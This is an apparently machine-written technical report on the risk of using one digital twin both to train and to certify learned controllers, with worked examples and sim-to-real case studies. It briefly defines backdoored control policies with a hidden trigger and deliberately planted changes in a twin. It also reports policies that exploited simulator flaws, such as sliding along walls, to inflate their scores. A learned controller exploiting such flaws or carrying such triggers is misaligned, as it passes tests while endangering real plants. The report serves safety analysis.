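# Common-mode risk when one digital twin both trains and certifies a learned controller

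## Learned controllers, digital twins and acceptance tests

A controller uses measurements from a plant to set its equipment. In a cooling plant it reads temperatures and sets fan speeds and valves. In a pump station it reads the water level in the sump (the pit where the water collects) and starts or stops the pumps. Traditionally an engineer writes the controller's rule, such as a thermostat's rule to switch the heating on below one temperature and off above another. A *learned controller* gets its rule from training. Engineers usually train it in a *simulator*, a program that imitates the plant, and then often use the same simulator to decide whether the controller may run the real equipment.

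### How training works

Most learned controllers come from *reinforcement learning*, which is trial and error with a score. At each step the controller receives the *state*, meaning the measurements that describe the plant at that moment, and puts out an *action*, such as a fan speed. The plant responds, and the training program computes a *reward*, a number that is higher when things went well. The rule that maps states to actions is the *policy*. Training runs through many *episodes*, each of them one stretch of operation, say a simulated day of pumping, and the program keeps adjusting the policy so that the rewards add up to more. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, a review of heating, ventilation and air-conditioning control, give the standard form of the sum:

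G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less.

For a building, a typical reward is the negative of a weighted sum of the electricity cost and a penalty for each degree a room is outside its comfort band. The weights matter because training increases the reward as written. If the penalty for warm rooms is too small, the best-scoring policy saves electricity by leaving people hot.

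In principle all this could happen on the real plant, but mistakes there can do real damage. Meta (2022) says it avoids experiments on a live data centre because a single miscalculation could cause a loss of power. Learning also takes a lot of practice. A controller that acts every 15 minutes makes about 35,000 decisions in a year, and early in training many of them are bad. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) puts the requirement for air traffic control at many thousands of hours of simulation.

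Some learned controllers can be trained without a simulator. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization* (2025) describes offline reinforcement learning, which fits the policy to a cooling system's past operating records. But operators run plants cautiously, so the records cover a narrow range of conditions, and a policy trained on them has little basis for choosing actions outside that range. This is one reason learned controllers are still usually trained in simulators.

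### The twin, the test and what can go wrong

A *digital twin*, or twin, is a simulation model of one particular plant, kept up to date with data from that plant. A twin of a pump station would contain that station's own pumps, pipe lengths and sump volume, and its maintainers would correct the pipe friction in the model when the simulated flows drift away from the measured ones. Engineers call this correction *calibration*. It usually means choosing the model parameters that give the smallest sum of squared differences between measured and simulated values. Some authors define the term "twin" more strictly. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) requires a link in both directions, with sensor data flowing into the twin and control flowing back to the plant. *AI Simulation by Digital Twins* (2025), a survey of twins in AI training, found such a link in 19 of 22 studies.

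No twin matches its plant in every detail, and many of the mismatches are harmless. A *model error* is an unintended mismatch that matters for control, such as using the friction value of new pipe to model thirty-year-old pipe. A *planted change* is a mismatch that somebody deliberately put into the twin to make the controller misbehave.

An *acceptance test* determines whether a controller may go into operation. For a cooling plant, engineers might run the controller through the hottest week on record with one chiller out of service, and pass it only if the air entering the servers stays between 18 and 27 °C throughout. A *false acceptance* occurs when a controller passes the test but is unsafe on the real plant.

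Such a test is supposed to provide both verification and validation. *Verification* means checking that a system meets its specification. If the specification for a pump station allows each pump six starts an hour, an engineer verifies the controller by counting starts. *Validation* means checking that the system does what its users need, such as keeping the streets dry in a storm. A controller can meet the limit on starts and still let the town flood, perhaps because the specification didn't cover the storm. In safety-critical work, customers often want verification and validation done by people who are independent of the developers in technique, management and funding.

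A *common-mode failure* (called a "common-cause failure" in many standards) occurs when one shared cause makes two supposedly separate safeguards fail. Suppose a pump station has a standby pump to take over if the main pump fails, but both draw power from one switchboard in the basement. If water reaches the switchboard, the station loses both pumps.

The last term, *backdoor*, comes from computer security. It means harmful behaviour that training has put into a policy and that appears only when the policy receives a chosen input, the *trigger*. A cooling policy with a backdoor might run the plant well for years, then close the chilled-water valves when the outdoor humidity sensor shows one particular sequence of readings.

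### One twin in both roles

Researchers in several fields now describe it as ordinary practice to train and test in the same simulated environment. Feldkamp, Giabbanelli and David (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation*, list both training environments and evaluation platforms among the things that simulation offers AI. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues go further in their review of building control, presenting the twin both as the source of the episodes from which a controller learns and as the place where that controller can be "exercised, benchmarked and falsified before it is allowed to actuate". The stated purpose is to verify the controller on a model instead of the live plant.

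The counts they cite are consistent with this description of the field's habits. In a survey by Wang and Hong, only 11% of studies of reinforcement learning for buildings had tested the controller in a real building. The rest had only simulated results. Some real-building trials have gone well. Silvestri and colleagues trained a controller on a simplified thermal model and then ran it in a real building for a two-month cooling season. It held the temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller and used no more energy.

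A data-centre project shows how one twin can be used for training, selection and live safety checks. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, built a twin of a real cooling system in EnergyPlus, a widely used building simulator, and calibrated it on historical data. They trained several learning algorithms in the twin and used it to tune the algorithms' settings. They also used it to reject policies that wasted energy or broke the temperature and humidity limits, and to choose the best of the rest. In the design for live operation, the software simulates each proposed action in the twin and moves any unsafe action to the nearest safe one. An expert can then review the simulated outcome if the operator wants.

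In Zhang and colleagues' twin, the best policy used 4.09% less energy than the conventional rules and stayed within the limits for the whole evaluation, though the abstract reads as though this happened in a working data centre. The twin's average error for total cooling-plant power was 1.86% against historical measurements, so the saving is only a little over twice the error. The result may still hold, because an error that affects the old rules and the new policy equally will mostly cancel out of the comparison. But it is hard to know whether the error does affect them equally without trying the policy on the plant.

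In the airspace project, Pepper and colleagues, from the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and the air traffic service NATS, built a twin of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages, using a record of over 20 million flights since 2016. They intend it as a unified environment for developing, training and evaluating AI agents, a term they use for any AI-based decision support for air traffic controllers. They give evidence for the twin's accuracy separately. One programming interface serves both training and benchmarking. Developers have used the twin to build five mature agents, some with hand-written rules and some with reinforcement learning.

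In two rounds of trials, in January and August 2025, agents took a copy of the assessment course for human trainees, and human assessors marked them. The rules-based agent went from "Unsatisfactory" in all four competencies to "Satisfactory" in three. The trials covered rules-based and optimisation-based agents, so they do not yet show a learned policy passing such a test, and none of the agents controls live traffic. For the course, the twin moves its aircraft with a separate component that imitates NATS's training simulator. The two roles therefore share an environment but not every equation in it, which affects which errors they have in common.

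Sometimes a simulator built for testing controllers is also used to train them. BOPTEST is a standard set of simulated buildings for evaluating advanced controllers. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning for HVAC Systems Control* (2025), it also supplies the rewards from which a controller learns.

### Why operators do it

Cost is probably the most obvious reason to use the same twin for training and certification. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues name high cost and a shortage of skilled staff among the main obstacles to using twins in building operation. The expense continues after construction because the model has to be recalibrated as equipment ages and the use of the building changes. An owner who wanted a separate model for the acceptance test would have to pay for much of this work again, and that model would only provide a second opinion, without saving any energy.

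A digital twin can also run faster than real time. The airspace twin runs at about 10 times real time for the whole London area, 50 times for a single sector, and up to 200 times for the simplest scenarios. At 50 times real time, a controller can get ten thousand hours of practice in a little over eight days instead of nearly fourteen months. Engineers can then test the finished controller on more days of operation than they could observe on the plant.

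Engineers can create some conditions only in simulation. A pump station's operator cannot produce a fifty-year storm on demand, and no data-centre owner will let the servers overheat to test a controller. In a twin, engineers can run the storm as often as they like and expose every candidate controller to exactly the same one. *AI Simulation by Digital Twins* gives such safe and reproducible experiments as the reason twins suit reinforcement learning so well, and they are an equally good reason to use twins for testing.

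### Two controllers in service

Learned controllers are still rarely run for long periods on real equipment. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite a survey that found seven studies with more than a year of continuous operation in a real building, and none with more than two years. In the chemical industry, ENEOS Materials has publicly described in unusual detail how it came to trust a learned controller.

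The controller runs part of a distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators there used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes because conventional automation had not worked. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a report on a 2026 conference talk by an ENEOS manager, ENEOS and its supplier Yokogawa first built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller on it. Engineers then checked the controller's actions against plant data and their own knowledge of the process. If they could not explain its behaviour, or the energy benefit was unclear, it was trained further.

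For the next six months, the operators read the recommended valve settings and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. After that, the policy moved the valves directly, within fixed limits. The existing alarms and interlocks (automatic protective shut-offs) stayed active, and operators could switch the policy off.

The first long unattended run, which Yokogawa (2022) announced as a world first, lasted 35 days. In interviews for Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall uneasy colleagues phoning to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. ENEOS formally adopted the controller after almost a year of field testing (Yokogawa, 2023), and it has now run for more than four years. The companies say it uses about 40% less steam than manual control. All of these accounts come from Yokogawa or from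 coverage it sponsored, so the figures are best read as the companies' own claims. Still, the accounts agree that field testing came after simulation and before formal adoption.

Meta's case is closer to using one simulator for both training and certification. In 2022, its engineers described their data-centre simulator as a place to test control policies. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) presented simulator-based training as part of the same effort and reported 20% less fan energy and 4% less water in a pilot region. Those savings come from working data centres, so they are stronger evidence than savings inside a twin.

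Experience on the plant also has limits. Six months of operators checking valve settings is good evidence only about the conditions that occur in that time. For a rare storm, or a fault too risky to trigger deliberately, even a careful owner relies on the simulator.

When one digital twin both trains a controller and supplies its acceptance test, a difference between the twin and the plant, accidental or deliberate, can distort the policy and keep the test from detecting the distortion. Passing the test then shows that the controller suits the twin, but not whether it is safe on the plant.

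## How an error in the twin passes through both training and testing

Training raises a policy's average score in the twin as far as it can. The acceptance test then estimates that same average from more episodes in the twin, so neither step measures the policy's score on the plant.

### Sampling error and model error

Suppose the test of a pump controller consists of 1,000 simulated storms. The average over those storms is the *test score*. Over an unlimited number of simulated storms the policy would settle at a long-run average, the *twin score*, and over an unlimited number of real storms it would settle at the *plant score*. The gap between the test result and the plant then splits into two parts:

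test score − plant score = (test score − twin score) + (twin score − plant score)

*Sampling error* is the difference between the test score and the twin score. It arises because a test has a limited number of episodes, which may happen to be easy. *Model error* causes the difference between the twin score and the plant score. A change deliberately hidden in the twin would also affect this second difference.

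Sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so running four times as many halves it. If 1,000 independent simulated storms produce no flood, an engineer can be 95% confident that the policy floods the simulated town in fewer than about 0.3% of such storms. With 10,000 storms and no flood, the limit falls to 0.03%. But both limits apply only to the twin. If the twin's pipe friction is wrong, the real flood rate could be 5%, and another million simulated storms would not reveal it.

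Careful engineers also change the random seeds and hold scenarios back. A *random seed* is the number that starts a simulator's random number generator, so a new seed gives new sensor noise and disturbances. A *held-out scenario* is one not used in training, such as last summer's weather. Both expose a policy that did well only through luck or by fitting its particular training episodes. But the simulator still applies the same equations to the new noise and weather, so the model error remains.

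To estimate the model error, somebody has to run the policy on the real system. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, work out how to do this for robot arms with as few real trials as possible. They run each real trial a second time in simulation, with the same objects in the same positions, and then compute:

estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real − simulated) over the paired trials

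The correction from the paired trials is called the "rectifier". The simulated average can come from a very large number of runs, but the rectifier depends on the few real trials. If scores run from 0 to 1, the rectifier could be anything from −1 to 1, so without real trials the simulations put no limit on the real score. Badithela and colleagues warn that bounds based on simulation alone can be biased. In their experiments, adding simulation reduced the number of real trials needed for a given precision by 20–25%. In another case they show, the simulator was so inaccurate that it did not reduce the number at all.

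### Why training makes the model error worse

When an engineer writes a control rule without using the twin, the twin's errors can raise or lower the rule's score. Training in the twin makes an inflated score more likely, because it keeps the policies that score well there, and some of them score well because of the twin's errors.

Suppose ten candidate policies would all do equally well on the plant, but the twin's score for each is wrong by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2%. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score will be about 3% too high on average. With 1,000 candidates, it will be about 6.5% too high. Choosing the highest score is enough to produce this overestimate, even though the twin isn't biased in favour of any policy and there is no sampling error. Reinforcement learning tries far more than 1,000 versions of a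 policy, but most of them are similar, so their errors are not independent and the overestimate grows more slowly than it would if they were.

Retesting the winning policy in the same twin can't reveal an advantage that came from an error in the twin's equations, because the error gives the policy the same undeserved 3% in every test. New seeds will usually expose a policy that won because its training episodes were easy, since it won't get the same episodes again.

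The twin is also likely to be least accurate in the operating conditions that the policy learns to favor. A new policy that saves energy probably runs the plant in ways that are rare in the calibration records, such as with warmer water or slower fans. So a twin can match last year's data within 2% and still be badly wrong about how the plant behaves under the new policy.

As early as 2010, Koos and colleagues hypothesized that the best solutions in simulation often depend on phenomena that the simulator reproduces poorly. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, cites this hypothesis and also describes a simpler failure. Simulators often underestimate friction, and a policy trained in such a simulator may give motor commands too weak to get the robot moving. The policy is tuned to a machine with less friction than the real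 one, without exploiting any quirk of the simulator. The following example shows the same kind of failure and is small enough to solve exactly.

### A tank with the wrong delay

A controller keeps the water in a tank at a set level by adjusting the inflow. Let x be the distance of the level from its target. The controller reads the level and corrects it in proportion to x, but the correction takes effect only after a delay of d seconds, because the sensor averages its readings and the valve takes time to move. The level then obeys

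dx/dt = −K x(t − d)

The *gain* K is the strength of the correction and the only number training has to find. If K is too small, the level returns slowly. If it is too large, the controller keeps adding water after the level has recovered, overshoots, and then overcorrects the other way.

*Optimal Network Topology of Multi-Agent Systems subject to Computation and Communication Latency* (Ballotta, Jovanović and Schenato, 2021) uses this equation for vehicles that exchange delayed messages, and the same mathematics applies to a tank. The level settles only if Kd is between 0 and π/2 (about 1.571). At the upper limit, the level swings steadily, without growing or dying away. Such a swing, x = cos(ωt), fits the equation only if ωd = π/2 and K = ω, which gives Kd = π/2.

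Below the limit, a natural measure of quality is the squared error added up over time after a single disturbance has pushed the level one unit off target:

cost = (1 + sin Kd) / (2K cos Kd)

Setting the derivative with respect to K to zero gives Kd = cos Kd, and the only solution is Kd = 0.739.

Now suppose the twin has d = 1 second. Training in the twin minimizes the cost and gives K = 0.739 per second. This controller is excellent in the twin, where it reduces a one-centimetre disturbance to less than a tenth of a millimetre in ten seconds.

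On the real tank the delay is 2.5 seconds, perhaps because the twin's builders left out the slow valve. Kd is now 0.739 × 2.5 = 1.85, which is above the limit, so the level oscillates with growing amplitude. Solving the equation for this delay shows that each swing takes about 9.6 seconds and is about 56% larger than the one before. A disturbance of one centimetre becomes a swing of about 16 centimetres within a minute. In a real tank the growth would stop when the valve could open or close no further, and the valve would then keep moving between fully open and fully closed.

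The right gain for the real tank is 0.739 / 2.5 = 0.296 per second. Comparing the two gains shows why training in the twin would never choose it:

| Gain K (per second) | Cost in the twin, d = 1 s | Cost on the plant, d = 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.739 | 1.53 | grows without limit |
| 0.296 | 2.28 | 3.83 |

In the twin, the safe gain has a 49% higher loss than the unsafe one. A training program that works perfectly will therefore choose the controller that makes the tank unstable over the safe one.

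The controller then passes every ordinary test in the twin. The level would settle after each of 10,000 random disturbances with new seeds. Because the equation is linear, a disturbance ten times as large would give the same curve at ten times the height. Even if an engineer suspected the delay and doubled it to 2 seconds, Kd would be 1.48, still under the limit, and the level would settle, though slowly. The controller becomes unstable only when the delay exceeds about 2.1 seconds.

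The owner would have caught the error by moving the valve on the real tank and timing how long the level took to respond. But in this example the owner had no reason to do so, because the training and test results agreed.

### Simulation optimisation bias

A common remedy is *domain randomisation*, in which engineers vary the simulator's parameters, such as masses, friction and delays, from episode to episode so that the policy cannot rely on any single set of values. In *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) measure how much a simulated score still overestimates performance after randomisation. They call this overestimate the *simulation optimisation bias*.

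Write θ for the adjustable numbers inside the policy and ξ for one set of simulator parameters. J(θ, ξ) is the expected score of policy θ in simulator ξ. Training draws n simulators at random and maximises the average score over them, Ĵₙ(θ). The bias is

b = E[ max Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max E[ J(θ, ξ) ] ≥ 0

where both maxima are over θ and E is the average over random draws of ξ. The left-hand term is the best score that training finds on its n simulators, averaged over many repetitions of the whole exercise. The right-hand term is the best score that any single policy can achieve over the full range of simulators.

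The bias can't be negative. Training maximises the score on the n simulators drawn, so the policy it finds scores at least as well on them as the policy that is best over the full range. This is true for every draw, so it is also true on average. Muratore and colleagues also show that the bias shrinks or stays the same as n increases.

A catapult example illustrates the formula. The catapult is on either Mars or Venus, where gravity and the spring differ, and its passenger wants to fly as low as possible. Optimising the spring setting over 30 random draws of the planet gave a simulated optimum that was too optimistic by about 0.91 metres of height.

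Nobody can compute the bias exactly for a real problem, so Muratore and colleagues estimate a related quantity. They train a candidate policy on one set of simulators and several reference policies on fresh sets, then measure how far the candidate falls short of each reference policy on that policy's own simulators. If the shortfall might still be too large, they repeat the process with more simulators. They tried the resulting policies on two laboratory machines, one that balances a ball on a plate and another that balances a pole on a cart, and most of the transfers worked. Policies trained on one fixed set of parameters solved the same tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in all but two trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole.

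This is good evidence for varying the simulator, but both terms of the formula are averages over the same family of simulators, so b measures the overestimate for another member of that family. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that applying the result to a real machine means assuming the machine belongs to the family too, which nobody can guarantee. They report a larger gap between simulation and reality for the pole on the cart, and suspect the cause is effects their simulator left out, such as wear on a plastic gear.

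Suppose the tank's engineers are unsure of the delay and vary it evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds during training. As the number of draws grows, the simulation optimisation bias goes to zero, and the gain with the lowest average cost over that range is about 0.66 per second, slightly lower than before. On the real tank Kd is then about 1.65, still above 1.571, so the level still oscillates with growing amplitude. Training would have found a stable gain if the engineers had varied the delay up to 3 seconds, but they had no reason from the twin to suspect that the delay could be that long.

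### DEPLOY-RL, a statistical certificate for learned controllers

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, IJCAI 2026) presents a method for deciding whether to deploy a learned controller. Most papers on such controllers report how well a policy performs and leave that decision to others. The method takes a finished policy and returns "deploy", "no-deploy" or "abstain". If it abstains, a conventional controller runs the plant instead.

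The method starts from a *deployment contract*, a written description of the conditions the controller must handle. It specifies how often each level of sensor noise, delay and drift should occur, with 70% normal conditions and 30% stressful ones. It also sets the highest acceptable failure probability, here 5%. Jang and colleagues score each run on how often the policy violates limits, how bad the worst cases are, and how long recovery takes, and they count a run as a failure if it scores below 0.8 out of 1.

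They then keep three sets of data apart:

- D1 is for finding failures. A search program picks simulated conditions close to the boundary between success and failure, where one more run tells it most.
- D2 is for training a *certifier*, a small neural network that predicts a policy's failure risk from a summary of the search.
- D3 is for calibration. The researchers compare the certifier's predictions with the outcomes for 500 other policies and work out how large a safety margin the predictions need.

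The method approves a policy only if its predicted risk plus the safety margin is at most 5%. It rejects the policy if the prediction alone is above 5%, and otherwise abstains. The method uses three separate sets because a search for failures deliberately collects unusual conditions, and reusing them for calibration would mean the margin no longer matched the conditions in the contract. The researchers prove that the chance of a policy being both unsafe and approved is at most 10% if the sets are kept separate and the new policy comes from the same source as the calibration policies.

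Jang and colleagues tested DEPLOY-RL on a twin of a paper mill and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control researchers have used as a benchmark since the 1990s. Of the policies DEPLOY-RL approved, 4.4% were unsafe, a share they call the *false-go rate*. The best competing method had a rate of 8.6%. DEPLOY-RL gave a definite answer, deploy or no-deploy, for 88.6% of policies, so it did not get its low rate by abstaining from most decisions.

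But "unsafe" here means unsafe in the simulator. To label a policy, the researchers run it through fresh simulated conditions from the contract and count the failures. They argue that 500 or more runs leave little noise in the label, which is true of sampling error. All three data sets and all the labels still depend on the simulators' equations, so the 4.4% measures how often the method disagrees with the simulator. If the paper-mill twin contained an error like the tank's delay, that error could affect the policies, the search for failures, the certifier's training data and the labels, and the false-go rate would still be 4.4%.

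In the paper's tests, a 10% shift from the contract's conditions raises the false-go rate to 7.2%, and a 30% shift raises it to 19.4%, so nearly one approved policy in five is unsafe. Repeated recalibration on newer data lowers the rate at a 30% shift to 9.2%. The paper describes the shift as a mismatch with the contract, which suggests that the mix of noise, delay and drift changed while the simulator's equations stayed the same. If so, these numbers measure how sensitive the certificate is to wrong operating conditions but not to wrong physics, which could have a smaller or much larger effect.

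A well-chosen contract can cover some model errors. The paper-mill contract varies delay, among other quantities, so a policy that fails at longer delays within the contract's range should score poorly. For the tank, a contract with delays up to 3 seconds would have exposed the bad gain. As with domain randomisation, this works for quantities that somebody thought to vary, over a range that includes the true value.

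Jang and colleagues acknowledge this. They call their guarantees "simulator-relative" and describe the method as one gate in a longer process. They recommend combining it with checks of the twin's accuracy, regular recalibration, and a period in *shadow mode*, in which the policy runs beside the working controller without moving any equipment. For the paper mill, they compared the twin with production records that its builders had set aside, looking at the spread of the values, how each value depended on earlier ones, and how the process responded to a sudden change of input, which is the kind of test that would reveal a wrong delay. However, the paper gives no figures for how closely the twin matched, and the records date from before any of the new policies controlled the mill.

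### What a formal proof covers

Mathematical proof can solve the problem that testing covers a limited number of cases, but that is not the only problem with testing. A proof of *closed-loop* safety treats the controller and the plant together, with the controller's actions changing the plant and the plant's measurements feeding back to the controller. The proof covers every starting condition in a stated set, so it has no sampling error.

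The proof still needs a description of the plant. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a neural network controls a plant model, typically a set of differential equations. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines such a system by its possible starting states, the network, the equations of motion, the possible disturbances, the length of a time step, the number of steps, and the states that count as unsafe at each step. The equations of motion and the disturbances are assumptions about the plant, so if an engineer copies them from the twin, the proof has the twin's errors too.

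Proofs also differ in how much they cover. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on an automatic drug-delivery system, explains that some tools check only the network, so their results can't show that the whole loop stays safe over time. Closed-loop tools such as NNV and Verisig 2.0 calculate, step by step, all the states that the network and plant could reach together. Their approximation errors build up with each step, so they can give guarantees only for a limited period.

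*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) avoids the time limit. It uses KeYmaera X, a program for proving theorems about systems that mix computer decisions with continuous motion, to prove that a car following another on a straight lane never hits it, however long the trip, provided that the car's controller keeps within certain limits. The proof allows the reaction time and braking force to vary within stated bounds, so it holds for a range of cars. Researchers can then check whether a particular neural network keeps within the controller limits.

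Prebet and colleagues found that the exercise's written specification didn't match the simulator supplied for training the network. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator's default settings, "brake" lowers a target speed by one step, and a separate controller adjusts the car's speed to match. If the car is travelling at 10 and its target is 20, "brake" changes the target to 15 and the car speeds up. The safety proof therefore applied to the specification and not to the simulator in which the supplied networks had learned to drive. When the researchers trained a new network with a real brake action, their verification tool still found many situations in which the car could crash.

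The proof check can find dangerous behaviour that never appears in simulation. In this case, writing down every assumption about the car exposed the mismatch, but only because the researchers had a description of the car that was separate from the simulator. If they had taken their equations from the simulator's code, "brake" would have meant the same in both, and they would have found no mismatch.

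For the tank, a one-line proof shows that with K = 0.739 per second, the level settles for every constant delay d below about 2.1 seconds, because Kd then stays below π/2. The proof is correct, and the twin's delay is well below that limit, but the real tank's delay is 2.5 seconds. The owner would learn that the proof doesn't cover the real tank only by measuring the delay on the plant.

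## Cases in which a simulated score hid a flaw in the simulator

A small robot that hits a cardboard box does little harm, so robotics researchers can readily check a simulated score on the real machine. Their experiments therefore give some of the clearest measurements of how far a simulated score can mislead.

### Policies that slid along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested nine policies that steer a small wheeled robot to a given point using its camera. They had trained all nine by reinforcement learning in Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces. A public competition in 2019 also ran in Habitat, entirely in simulation.

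The researchers set up cardboard obstacles in a laboratory room in three layouts, scanned each layout with a 3D camera and loaded the scans into Habitat. Each policy then drove the same 15 routes three times in the room and three times in the scanned copy, making 810 runs in total. The real runs took 40.5 hours and the simulated ones less than a minute.

They scored each policy by its success rate, which is the share of runs in which the robot stops within 20 cm of the goal, and by SPL (success weighted by path length), which also gives credit for a short route. They then computed the correlation between simulated and real scores across the nine policies. A correlation of 1 means that the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, and a correlation near 0 means that the simulated score is almost no help in predicting the real one.

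With the competition's settings, all but one of the policies succeeded nearly every time in simulation, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. The correlation between success in simulation and success on the robot was 0.18.

Kadian and colleagues traced much of the problem to collisions. When a simulated robot ran into a wall, Habitat let it slide along the wall, as many video games do. The real robot has bump sensors that make it stop. Sliding helped the robot in training because it let it take shortcuts. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from its start to its end, so some measured routes passed through walls and were shorter than the best possible route. Testing in held-out buildings would not have exposed this, because the simulated robot slid along their walls too.

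The researchers then tried 22 combinations of two simulator settings, sliding and the amount of random error in the robot's movements, while keeping the policies fixed. The best combination had no sliding and no random error. The competition's settings had no random error either, so the whole improvement came from turning sliding off:

| Simulated against real results, nine policies | Sliding on | Sliding off |
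|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies in the wrong order by SPL | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |

With sliding enabled in the simulator, three of the policies had almost the same simulated SPL, between 0.80 and 0.81, but on the robot they scored 0.74, 0.61 and 0.58. Anyone who saw only the simulated scores would have judged them equally good.

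In a larger collection of scanned homes and offices, turning sliding off cut the simulated SPL of the three policies trained with sliding by 42–47%. The SPL of the six policies trained without sliding fell by 13–38%, so sliding had raised their scores too.

The correlations are imprecise because there were only nine policies. A standard 95% interval is about −0.55 to 0.75 for the correlation of 0.18 and about 0.41 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.844. The researchers also used the same nine policies to choose the new settings and measure the improvement, so the corrected simulator would probably predict a tenth policy somewhat less well. But the explanation doesn't depend on the exact correlation, because a real robot can't slide through a corner.

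*What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023), a later study of robot arms and hands, found an even worse mismatch. It compared neural networks that robots use to interpret camera images. Scores on a standard simulated benchmark had a correlation of −0.475 with performance on real robots, so networks that did better on the benchmark tended to do worse in reality. The correlation was 0.895 when the simulation was built to match the laboratory.

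### Gaits that worked only in simulation

Researchers who evolve robot controllers, by varying them at random and keeping the best, had described the same problem years earlier. In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) studied a four-legged robot whose gait depends on only two numbers, and scored each gait by the distance the robot walked in ten seconds. In ten repetitions, the best gait found in simulation averaged 1,294 mm in the simulator and 411 mm on the robot.

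The simulated distances had a standard deviation of 55 mm, so the result looked very repeatable. On the robot, the standard deviation was 425 mm, larger than the average distance.

With only two numbers to vary, the researchers could map almost every possible gait. They ran 5,500 trials each on the robot and in the simulator. The simulated map had four main peaks, but the real one seemed to have only one important peak. In one region, the simulator predicted long distances where the real robot performed very badly. Mouret and colleagues attribute most of the gap to how the simulator handled feet slipping on the ground, and to fast, unstable gaits in which small errors grow quickly. In line with Koos's 2010 hypothesis, they conclude that the best simulated solutions are often highly dynamic ones that "strongly rely on unrealistic effects".

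Many other gaits walked more than 900 mm in both the simulator and reality. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux therefore developed the *transferability approach*, which searches for good gaits among those the simulator models accurately. During the search, the program occasionally runs a gait on the real robot and records how far its movement differs from the simulation. From about ten such trials, it learns to predict the mismatch for gaits not yet tried on the robot. It then looks for gaits with both a high simulated score and a small predicted mismatch.

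The method's gaits did better on the robot than those from any other method tested, including optimising directly on the robot with 20 trials. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) reports that one of them covered 1.19 metres in simulation and 1.09 metres in reality. The best possible gait covered about 1.5 metres, so the method gave up some performance for a simulated score close to the real one. It also needed real trials throughout the search, which are much easier to arrange for a toy-sized robot than for a chemical plant.

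### Learned world models

Programmers wrote the rules for collisions in Habitat. Since then, robotics researchers have also begun to test policies in *world models*, neural networks that learn from recordings to predict what a robot's camera will see next. The policy receives an image and chooses an action, the world model generates the next image, and this repeats until the task ends. A person or another AI model then judges from the generated video whether the robot succeeded.

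Four papers from 2026 report high correlations between simulated and real results. *RoboWorld* reports a correlation of 0.989 across eight policies from RoboArena, a leaderboard based on trials with real robots. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* reports 0.983 for six policies over 540 evaluations. That test was easier in one respect, because the world model received each policy's actions as a sequence fixed in advance, so a wrong image could not cause the policy to make further mistakes. *PlayWorld* reports 0.877. *WorldComposer*, whose simulated scenes resemble real ones without copying them exactly, reports 0.91.

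These figures are much better than the 0.18 for Habitat, but Kadian and colleagues had trained their policies in Habitat, where the policies could learn to exploit its errors. The RoboArena policies came from an existing leaderboard, and the four policies in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) had learned by imitating real-world data. A world model can predict the performance of such policies well and still give a misleading score to a policy trained inside it.

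Correlation also can't detect an error that affects every policy equally. If a simulator added 20 percentage points to every real success rate, the correlation would still be 1. The error wouldn't change which policy came out best, but it could let an inadequate policy pass an acceptance test with a fixed pass mark. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) says a simulator used for evaluation should preserve the policies' ranking, predicted success and risk profile. A high correlation is mainly evidence that it preserves the ranking.

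Several of the 2026 experiments found that simulated scores were too high. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* reports slightly higher scores in simulation than in reality. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both world models tested tended to make the tasks easier than they really were, although the comparison used only five real runs for each policy and task. *PlayWorld* describes "hallucinated success" in older world models. When a policy did something rare in the recordings, these models tended to generate either a familiar outcome or physically unrealistic motion.

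*DreamTrue* (2026) gives numbers for this kind of error, though it compares world models with a conventional simulator and not with real robots. For the baseline world models, the relation was roughly

predicted success rate = 0.919 × reference success rate + 0.087

A policy that always failed would get a predicted success rate of about 9%, while one that always succeeded would get about the right score. The overestimate was largest for weak policies, which an acceptance test exists mainly to reject, because the world models showed the robot completing tasks after it had failed to grasp the object.

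A simulated score can also be too low. *PrimeSim* (2026), which also used a conventional simulator as the reference, found that one world model underestimated the three strongest policies by 12 to 18 percentage points, even though its overall correlation was 0.91. The paper's new model stayed within 7 points of the reference for all eight policies.

### The Schiaparelli landing

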